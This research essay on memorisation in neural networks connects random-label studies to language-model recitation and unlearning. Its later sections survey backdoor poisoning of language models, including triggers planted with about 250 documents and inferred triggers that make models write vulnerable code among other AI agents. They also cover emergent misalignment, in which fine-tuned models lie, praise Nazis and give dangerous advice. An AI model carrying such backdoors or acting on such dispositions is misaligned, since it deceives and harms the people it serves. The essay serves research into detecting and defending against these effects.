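Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. "Bird", for example, includes many species, photographed from many angles. A few subpopulations are common, and a long tail of others is rare. Suppose a learner can't label a subpopulation reliably without at least one training example from it.

In a training set of n pictures, many subpopulations are represented by a single picture. Memorising that picture's label helps a learner classify new pictures if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all pictures, but is almost useless if the subpopulation is far rarer. The learner can't tell the two cases apart, so it risks losing accuracy if it fails to memorise any of these labels.

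The cost of skipping depends on how common a subpopulation is, on average, if it has appeared exactly once:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over all subpopulations. In Feldman's model, every one-off example the learner gets wrong adds at least τ to the learner's expected error on new data.

Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/n. A learner that guesses the labels of these examples at random from ten classes gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to a best possible error of about 15%.

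The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a picture is unlike any other in the data, its given label is usually still the best guess, so the learner should memorise it even though it may be wrong. But if a mislabelled frog resembles hundreds of correctly labelled ones, the learner can infer the true label, and memorising the wrong one may do harm. Memorising fully random labels has no benefit. Networks may fit them so readily because people have tuned training methods on data where memorising helps.

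Feldman's memorisation score for a training example is

P(network gives the example's label when trained with it) − P(network gives it when trained without it).

A typical image of a frog scores about 0, because the network would classify it correctly even without training on it. An image with a random label from ten classes scores up to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. On average, the mean score over a training set equals training accuracy minus test accuracy. For Zhang and colleagues' Inception network, this difference is about 0.14 with real labels and 0.90 with random ones.

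### Thousands of networks to score every picture

Calculating these scores directly would mean retraining many times without each of the 50,000 pictures, which would take millions of networks. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training set. About 2,800 networks trained on any given picture and the other 1,200 did not, so they could use the same networks to score every picture. They did the same with 2,000 networks on ImageNet.

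About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring pictures were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but its direction is striking because the removed pictures included the mislabelled ones.

The theory also predicts, more specifically, that single memorised pictures should help with particular test pictures. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which including a memorised training picture raised the chance of getting a test picture right by at least 15 percentage points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of its 10,000 test pictures, and 774 of those test pictures were paired with only one training picture. Removing the training pictures in these pairs lowered accuracy from 72% to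 45% on the 888 test pictures and from 76.1% to 73.5% on the whole test set. Nearly all of the overall drop came from the 888.

This is good evidence that memorising exceptions helps on these datasets. Some of the benefit comes from how people collected the pictures, because the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from one series. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker and usually showed similar things without being near-copies. MNIST, where digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, had only 35 pairs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far theoretical results in this area apply to typical datasets.

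### Why a memorised example looks flat on average

The memorisation score identifies memorised examples but not the weights that hold them. For that, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the shape of the loss. If training has reached a low point of the loss, moving the weights a distance t in some direction raises it by about

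½ × curvature × t².

A small change to the weights raises the loss a lot in a direction with high curvature but barely affects it in a flat direction.

Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, because the network gets the example right only with finely adjusted weights. Merullo and colleagues point out that when the loss is averaged over many examples, the directions used for memorisation are flatter than those that many examples share. Suppose one of 10,000 examples depends on a direction that no other example uses, with a curvature of 1,000 for that example and zero for the rest. The average curvature in that direction is 0.1. A direction that all the examples use, with a curvature of 2 for each, has an average curvature of 2. This is 20 times the average for the first direction, even though the first is 500 times sharper for the one example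 that uses it.

To apply this to a weight matrix W, they needed the curvature in millions of directions, which is too expensive to calculate exactly. They used an approximation called K-FAC:

1. Run a sample of data through the network. Record the inputs to W, and the gradients of the loss with respect to its outputs.
2. Find the main directions v₁, v₂, … of the inputs, with strengths μ₁, μ₂, …, and the main directions u₁, u₂, … of the gradients, with strengths λ₁, λ₂, ….
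3. Write W as a sum of pieces Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. These are outer products, like the facts in an associative memory. Each piece responds to inputs along vⱼ and changes the output along uᵢ.
4. Estimate the curvature for each piece as λᵢμⱼ. It is high if inputs often point along vⱼ and the loss is sensitive to changes along uᵢ.
5. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

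For example, if the λs are 9 and 1 and the μs are 4 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. Keeping 75% of the total requires the first two pieces, and the edit deletes the others.

The calculation needs no list of memorised examples, although Merullo and colleagues did use such examples to choose which layers to edit.

### The same edit on labels and on text

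For the image test, Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet, with random labels on 10% of the pictures. They edited the MLP layers in the first and last of its 12 blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature. For comparison, they tried a simpler edit that removes the components of each matrix with the smallest singular values and doesn't use any data.

| | Random labels reproduced | True labels given for the same pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
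|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Singular-value edit | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

After the curvature edit, the network classified the mislabelled pictures almost as well as new ones. It still had enough general knowledge to recognise them once the stored labels no longer interfered. The edit didn't repair all the damage from the wrong labels, since a network of the same design trained without them reached 77.2% on new pictures.

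Merullo and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model OLMo 2. They collected passages from its training data that it could continue word for word for 48 tokens after a 64-token prompt, then edited MLP layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. The share of passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Balanced Subnet, an existing method that is given a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to remove, did about as well on the passages (6.0%), but the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations.

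The method transfers in the sense that directions with low average curvature matter for recitation as well as for random labels. But the edit improved the image classifier's performance on its ordinary task, while it raised the language model's perplexity on other text by 20%. The classifier benefited from losing the labels it had memorised because they were wrong. The directions removed from the language model also held information it used to predict other text.

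### What else the edit removed

To find out what those things were, Merullo and colleagues tested the edited language model on a range of tasks.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
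| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA with a source to read | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Logical deduction with five objects | 40.4% | 40.4% | 100% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The model could still find a fact in a text but had become worse at recalling facts from memory, especially rare ones. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. This fits the averaging argument, because many training passages use a common fact and few use a rare one.

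Arithmetic is harder to explain. In one word problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the original model memorised many sums or calculates them with a precise mechanism that little else uses.

The second possibility limits what the method can show. Low average curvature means that few inputs depend on a direction, so a genuine rule can have low curvature if it applies to only a small part of the data. The circuit that adds numbers modulo 113 is general within its task, but in a model trained mostly on prose, it would have low curvature, as a memorised passage does. In the classifier with random labels, the researchers knew which pictures had wrong labels and could check that the model had lost those labels, but they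 have no such list for arithmetic.

Curvature has limits in other models too. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a related measure, curvature with respect to the input, and reports that it helps show when an image generator as a whole is memorising. It doesn't reveal how many copies of a single picture were in the training data. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses flat directions for the opposite purpose, writing new information into them so that edits do less damage to a model's general abilities.

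Merullo and colleagues warn that the memorised text may return after further training, and they don't claim to have erased it. When they shifted the starting point of the prompts, the longest exact match rose from about 7 tokens to 13.

### How much text models can recite

Language models recite only a small part of their training data, but they can recite a great deal of particular works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3 and later models from Meta had memorised very large parts of some popular books, and that a highly memorised book could be reconstructed. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering four whole books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model released in 2025, though extraction doesn't always succeed.

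How much text models memorise varies greatly between books. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the models had memorised much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of *Orlando*, of which most had memorised very little. Larger models generally had more memorised text at risk of extraction. Counting only exact matches missed passages that a model reproduced with a corrected typo or a different line break.

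*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) studies more ordinary material by comparing models trained with and without particular code, much as Feldman's score does. By this measure, one model had memorised about 0.5% of the functions nearly word for word. On some datasets, it had memorised up to 50% more functions than a smaller model trained on the same data.

### Natural text is easier to store than shuffled text

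If language models memorised passages the way networks store random labels, it shouldn't matter whether a passage made sense. Huang, Yang and Potts tested this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) by continuing to train Pythia models on data with new passages inserted at regular intervals. They used 100 passages from web pages published after Pythia's training data was collected, and a second set with the same tokens in shuffled order. For each model, they also trained a control model on the same data without the inserted passages.

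The models usually memorised longer stretches of the natural passages than of the shuffled ones. Models from later in Pythia's training memorised more of both. One exposure was never enough to memorise a long passage. With 128 examples per batch, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could then recite at most about 12 tokens of a natural passage, and larger batches reduced this number. For shuffled passages, the figure was about 5 tokens whatever the batch size.

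Part of the advantage is that the model doesn't have to store every token. The control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens without ever having trained on the passages. For the rest, Huang and colleagues copied internal results from the model that had memorised a passage into the control model. When this made the control model produce the next memorised token, its own layers could usually compute much of what was needed. In most layers, more than half of the effect remained when they copied only the layer's input and let the control model compute the output. The effect fell much further in a few early layers, so in the memorising model these layers probably hold more of what is specific to the passage.

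A model therefore recites text partly from stored details and partly by filling in the rest with its general knowledge of language. Du and colleagues found something similar with wrong sums, which their networks stored partly as changes to the result of a working rule. A network trained only on random labels has no such knowledge to draw on, so it isn't a good guide to how models fill in missing details.

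This also makes memorised text hard to remove. Huang and colleagues tested methods for making a small model forget particular passages. They used prompts that started at different points or replaced a word with a similar one. For two of the methods, these prompts raised the share of passages the model could still complete in full from 22% to 56%.

### Random strings in trained models

In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) studied random strings, a text counterpart to random labels, in models that already knew a language. They repeatedly trained Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 models on strings of up to 1,024 random letters. Most models first learned which letters occurred and guessed among them. Only then did they begin to memorise the letter at each position, in no particular order.

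Strings drawn from 26 letters were harder to guess than strings drawn from two, but the models memorised them in fewer epochs. This is odd if memorisation time depends on the amount of information, because 1,024 letters hold about 4,800 bits with the larger alphabet and only 1,024 with the smaller one. A possible reason is that the models mostly use the preceding few letters to identify each position in the string. With two letters, there are only 32 sequences of five, so each occurs about 32 times in the string. With 26 letters, there are nearly 12 million, and almost every sequence of five in the string is unique. But Speicher and colleagues also made strings in which short sequences were more informative, and these weren't easier to memorise, so the explanation is incomplete.

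The result seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that natural text, which is easier to predict, is also easier to memorise, but the two experiments changed different things. Grammar and meaning let a model fill in parts of a natural passage, whereas a small alphabet only improves the model's guesses and makes positions in the string harder to tell apart.

Practice also sped up memorisation. A Pythia model with a billion parameters needed 29 epochs to memorise its first 26-letter string but only 8 after memorising 15 others. The model forgot earlier strings as it learned new ones, but more slowly as the series went on. Earlier training therefore affects how fast a model stores noise, so learning times from classifiers trained from scratch may not apply to language models.

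### When recitation begins

Image classifiers trained on some wrong labels learn the patterns first and the wrong labels later. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found no such order in the Pythia language models. They tracked passages that the finished models could recite and similar passages that the models couldn't. In the one-billion-parameter model, the loss on the two groups began to differ within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted over 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages. Its score on a basic grammar test levelled off at about the same time.

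They also estimated how each training update would affect these passages. When a passage occurred more than five times in the training data, updates from other text kept undoing part of what the model had stored, so the model needed the repetitions to relearn it. This interference had little effect on passages the model had memorised from five or fewer occurrences. With a fixed list of random labels, the repetition is automatic, because the network trains on every label once per epoch.

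Setting a tiny share of the parameters to zero stopped the models from reproducing the passages and barely affected their loss on other text. In models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. That head is unlikely to contain all the passages. It may be part of a shared mechanism for reproducing them, and the details could remain elsewhere in the weights. The result may therefore be compatible with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that memorised text is very hard to isolate, although it appears to contradict it. Eichin and colleagues tested the original prompts and leave open how robust the removal is and whether their findings apply to noisy labels.

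### Random strings come out more cleanly

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, compared stored noise and stored text in one experiment. They trained small language models on 20,000 simple children's stories. In one version, they added 100 ordinary stories and repeated each 128 times. In the other, they also attached random tokens to the 100 repeated stories. They then searched for the neurons responsible for the repeated material and switched them off.

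With the better of two search methods, this removed the random strings effectively, with little other damage. It removed less of the ordinary stories and did more harm to the model's predictions on new stories. Tests on random strings can therefore overstate how well a method would remove the text that people want a model to forget. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that the model stores natural stories using the same features it needs for language in general. They prove that gradient descent favours this kind of solution in a simplified linear network.

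Their alternative adapts example-tied dropout, which Maini and colleagues had used on mislabelled images. In each MLP layer, all documents share 70% of the neurons. The other 30% are "memorisation sinks", which the researchers remove after training. Each document activates its own fixed selection of sinks. These selections overlap, so documents don't each need a separate set.

This works because of the interference that Eichin and colleagues later measured in Pythia. In the shared neurons, training on other documents keeps overwriting the details of a repeated story, while what the stories have in common builds up. A story's sink neurons are inactive for most other documents, so the details last longer there. A stricter version, in which repeated and unrepeated text trained separate neurons, worked badly. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories and still came to rely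 on the neurons that the researchers planned to remove.

Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens of mostly web text. Removing the sinks reduced memorisation, closing at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and on new ones. The models still kept much of the benefit of repetition, predicting new stories better than, or about as well as, models trained on each story only once.

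The method requires knowing which documents are copies of each other. In small-scale tests, it still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it worked much less well at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues have not yet tested whether someone could deliberately extract the stories after the sinks are removed.

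## Backdoors and harmful fine-tuning: arbitrary links or learned meaning

Backdoors and random labels both tie an input to an output only because the training data does. If language models store backdoors the way classifiers store shuffled labels, experiments with random labels should help people find backdoors, as Hobbhahn hoped. The comparison works fairly well for a meaningless trigger with a fixed response, but much less well for harmful fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of bad examples. Models fine-tuned this way often learn what the examples have in common and apply it in very different situations.

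### Poisoning with 250 documents

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest test of fixed triggers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to link a meaningless trigger to gibberish, a harmless response that is easy to measure.

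Each model continued 300 new passages with and without the trigger, and the test compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of 50 with the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents weren't enough.

Larger models usually train on more text, so the same 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model (about one document per 48 million tokens) and only 0.00016% for the largest (about one per billion). Earlier studies had assumed that this percentage must stay fixed for an attack to work, which would make large models hard to poison.

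Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already trained chat model, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

### Room and repetition

Measurements of capacity give no reason to expect that a larger model would need more poisoned documents. At 3.6 bits per parameter, even the smallest of these models can store about two billion bits. The gibberish was different in every document, so memorising it would have been useless, and the model only had to store the trigger and the rule that gibberish follows it.

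A threshold between 100 and 250 documents is in the same broad range as the amount of repetition in studies of random labels and invented facts. Attri and Guth's classifiers needed about 36 to 59 presentations of each random label, and Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on each invented fact 100 or 1,000 times. The tasks and the measures of success are too different for a closer comparison.

More surprisingly, the gaps between repetitions mattered little. Eichin and colleagues found that training on other text keeps undoing part of what a model has stored, and Souly and colleagues' largest model had about 20 times as much other text between poisoned documents as their smallest. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, so the two effects may roughly cancel. That can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller sizes on half and on double the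 usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. Perhaps ordinary text does little damage to the backdoor because it never contains the trigger. It does some damage, though, since the backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned Pythia model on more clean text.

Model size alone may make a backdoor more likely to succeed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on equal amounts of text with the same share of poison, and the backdoor succeeded more often in the larger models.

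A fixed trigger also tends to stay specific. In the Pythia experiments, similar-looking triggers mostly had no effect, especially after further clean training. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested an adapter fine-tuned on a trigger that cited a section of a technical standard. The researchers had expected the adapter to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, because this general pattern seemed more compact than memorising eight specific tokens. They tried 42 openings, including the trigger itself, and found that the adapter had learned something narrower.

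A backdoor still differs from a memorised random label because it is a general rule with an arbitrary condition. It works in passages the model has never seen, while a memorised label applies to only one picture. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) describes a backdoor as the model memorising the trigger, rather than whole examples, because the trigger is repeated in the training data.

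### An arbitrary trigger for an existing ability

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted three-word triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. Lasnier and colleagues compared real triggers with fake ones of the same length and copied internal activations from one case to the other. The information that distinguishes a real trigger formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers.

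They then listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and made a second list for ordinary text, where a French passage, for example, leads the model to continue in French. The lists shared between three and six heads, while chance would give almost no overlap. The models therefore seem to recognise the trigger early and then use heads that already control the output language.

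The overlap alone doesn't prove that the shared heads cause the triggered behavior. Disabling them disrupted triggered German output but had no significant effect on French output in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default language for these models, which trained on a lot of it. They leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts in the same way.

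Recognition of the trigger in early layers is consistent with older work. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) found that the first MLP layers mattered most for a backdoor, and that replacing those layers' outputs with simpler ones could remove or modify it. Pythia's early MLP layers also retrieve athletes' sports. So even when the trigger is meaningless, only part of the backdoor resembles a stored random label, because the response can draw on abilities that a network trained purely on noise doesn't have.

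### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model's behaviour changed far beyond programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They counted 20% of answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, and 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

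The data did not require this, because the model could have memorised the 6,000 answers or learned only to write insecure code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They also trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Each set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, but the matching sets of good advice did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had the same effect on a different model. A reward is a single number, with much less information than a written answer, so the model can't have copied its new behaviour from details in the examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on something already present in the model.

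### The same code with a different purpose

Betley and colleagues tested whether the insecure code alone causes broad misalignment by using a control dataset in which users ask for the same code for teaching purposes. The misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the code's apparent purpose matters.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, changed the apparent purpose of the training examples by putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each one. They removed this instruction for testing. Models trained this way gave far fewer misaligned answers but still had the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code. The instruction worked even for training data without harmful content. For example, one dataset that only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had caused some misalignment without the instruction.

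They then compared several instructions on the insecure code. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented the bad behaviour from spreading, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention them failed, as did a meaningless token. This comparison is the most informative for the analogy with random labels because all the instructions were present throughout training and absent in the test, so a model that stored arbitrary links could have tied the bad behaviour to any of them. Instead, only the instructions that accounted for the behaviour stopped it from spreading.

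Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1, trained on the educational version, still gives misaligned answers when a question contains cues from its training prompts. The educational purpose had confined the misalignment to such questions but not prevented it. Nadaf found no benefit in the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model, of which 4.5% to 8.0% were misaligned after educational training, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after ordinary training on insecure code. The purpose did affect the first training update, which pushed the model about 7% harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational purpose. The control therefore has a clear effect in large commercial models, but it may be weak in smaller ones.

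*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in response length, a surface detail, explained most of the apparent effect. When response lengths were equalised, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

### Triggers that a model infers

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) gives an example with no harmful content. After training on outdated names for birds, a model behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, according to the summary in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026). The model could have memorised each old name as a separate arbitrary fact, but the obvious explanation for all of them together is that someone wrote them long ago. In inductive backdoors, the model likewise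 infers the trigger instead of memorising it.

*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) tests how widely an inferred trigger generalises. The researchers trained models to write vulnerable code when there were signs that they were working alongside other AI agents, then tested them on five kinds of sign absent from the training data. After training on a broad range of signs, the model misbehaved in 97.6% of cases by one measure and 66% by another that was stricter or less sensitive. After training on a narrow range, it misbehaved in 18.5% of cases by the first measure. The broad dataset was also larger, so the difference may not be due to variety alone. Still, the result suggests that fixed triggers stay narrow because the model can memorise an exact string instead of learning the meaning that varied signs share.

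A trigger's meaning can matter even when the trigger appears explicitly in the training data. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026), every training example was harmful and contained a trigger. The three models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with the trigger and at most 1.0% of the time without it. Rephrased triggers also produced misaligned answers.

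Triggers can also arise by accident. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

People are not good at predicting what a model will infer from its training data. Ye and colleagues used automated search to collect 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects, across eight behaviours. In 63% of trials on a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the data caused, when guessing would give 50%. A leading language model did so in 86%. The search favoured datasets whose effects are hard to predict, so these figures don't apply to training data in general. They do show that a model can pick up on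 something the examples share that a person reading them may not see.

### What a shared explanation offers

A small calculation shows why random labels are different. Suppose the odds are 1 to 99 that the author of some code is malicious. Suppose also that malicious authors write insecure code 90% of the time and other authors 10% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds by nine:

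1 : 99 → 9 : 99 → 81 : 99 → 729 : 99.

After three examples, the probability of a malicious author is about 88%. With random labels from ten classes, every label has a probability of 10% whether or not the author is malicious, so the odds of a malicious author are still 1 to 99 after 50,000 examples.

Gradient descent may reach a similar result without carrying out this calculation. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas from its original training text, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious persona makes insecure code more likely, which reduces the training loss on all 6,000 examples at once. It also makes the persona's other behaviour more likely.

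Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that such characters play a part. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced such answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that in several models, fine-tuning amplified the same kinds of features, including ones for sarcasm, manipulation and role play, but that most of the features that changed had no clear link to alignment.

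Nadaf looked for the structure before any harmful training, by having an ordinary chat model read identical answers, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recording how its activations differed. The differences lay along a few directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow habit, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn the habit without becoming misaligned.

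Explanations of why training would favour the broad change are still conjecture. Rules take less capacity to store than tables, which explains why a model might not store 6,000 separate exceptions. But this doesn't explain why the model becomes malicious, because "write insecure code" is also a single rule. The broad rule might take less capacity to store because it needs no condition limiting it to code. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) cites a paper by Soligo and colleagues that similarly argues that training finds the broad solution more easily.

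Some evidence fits this idea. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject. None reduced broad misalignment without worsening the fit to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with 10% ordinary conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the share was 25.0% when they asked for answers in the format of a Python string. A malicious character would fit the ordinary conversations badly, so a character that is malicious only in some contexts fits the mixed data better.

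Saxena's result is harder to reconcile with this theory. Every example in those datasets was harmful, so a model could have dropped the trigger and become harmful in general without any increase in training loss, but all three models kept the condition. Nadaf also found that the model can't move along the malicious directions without raising its original loss, contrary to one version of the theory. The loss was about seven times as sharply curved along these directions as along random ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad effect as contested, and I think that is right. The evidence that models use existing characters is much better than the evidence about why training selects them.

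### When a model recognises that a label is wrong

An image classifier starts with random weights, so labelling a frog "truck" doesn't contradict anything it has learned. But a language model has already learned many of the answers that fine-tuning is meant to change.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels from nearly right to absurd. In mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on the mildest errors, and over 60% after training on the worst. The model also gave wrong answers to new problems, but in multiple-choice tests it still assigned more probability to the true answers. Similarly, Du and colleagues' addition networks still computed the true sum internally when they output a memorised error.

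A more controlled comparison used 12 false claims about recent events. One version of the training data told the model to assert the claim, and the other described a coherent world in which the claim was true. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims. Models that still represented the true fact after training tended to be the most misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 when they had been told to assert the false claim.

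Belief can't be the only factor, because models that still believed the truth to the same degree were more misaligned after one version than after the other. The two versions also differ in wording. The result still limits the use of noise as a model organism, because random labels on familiar material are mostly wrong, and a trained language model may treat many wrong answers as evidence about who is answering. To test storage cleanly, a random-label experiment on such a model would need meaningless inputs, like the random strings of Speicher and colleagues.

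### Unlearning what a model can work out

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Success is easy to define with random labels because no label can be inferred from the others. When Maini and colleagues switched off the neurons reserved for individual pictures, the network could not infer the lost labels from those that remained.

Facts in a language model often support each other. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley from the Harry Potter books. A model that no longer recalls that they are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly, and can infer the rest. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes a stricter definition. Let K be the set of facts a model knows, U the facts that the method removes, and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions. The method deeply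 unlearns a fact k only if

k is not in Ω(K ∖ U, R),

where Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules.

In the example, the model stores four parent-child links. If one shared parent is enough to infer that two people are siblings, then someone who deletes the sibling fact must also delete at least one link to Arthur and one to Molly, or the model could still infer it. People may want to keep those links. An edit that stops a model from reciting a passage has the same limit, because the model may still be able to infer what the passage said.

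Behaviour that a model has generalised from examples is also hard to remove, although Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal on their questions. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights after training, and none removed the disposition. Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. These models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when a question resembled a programming task.
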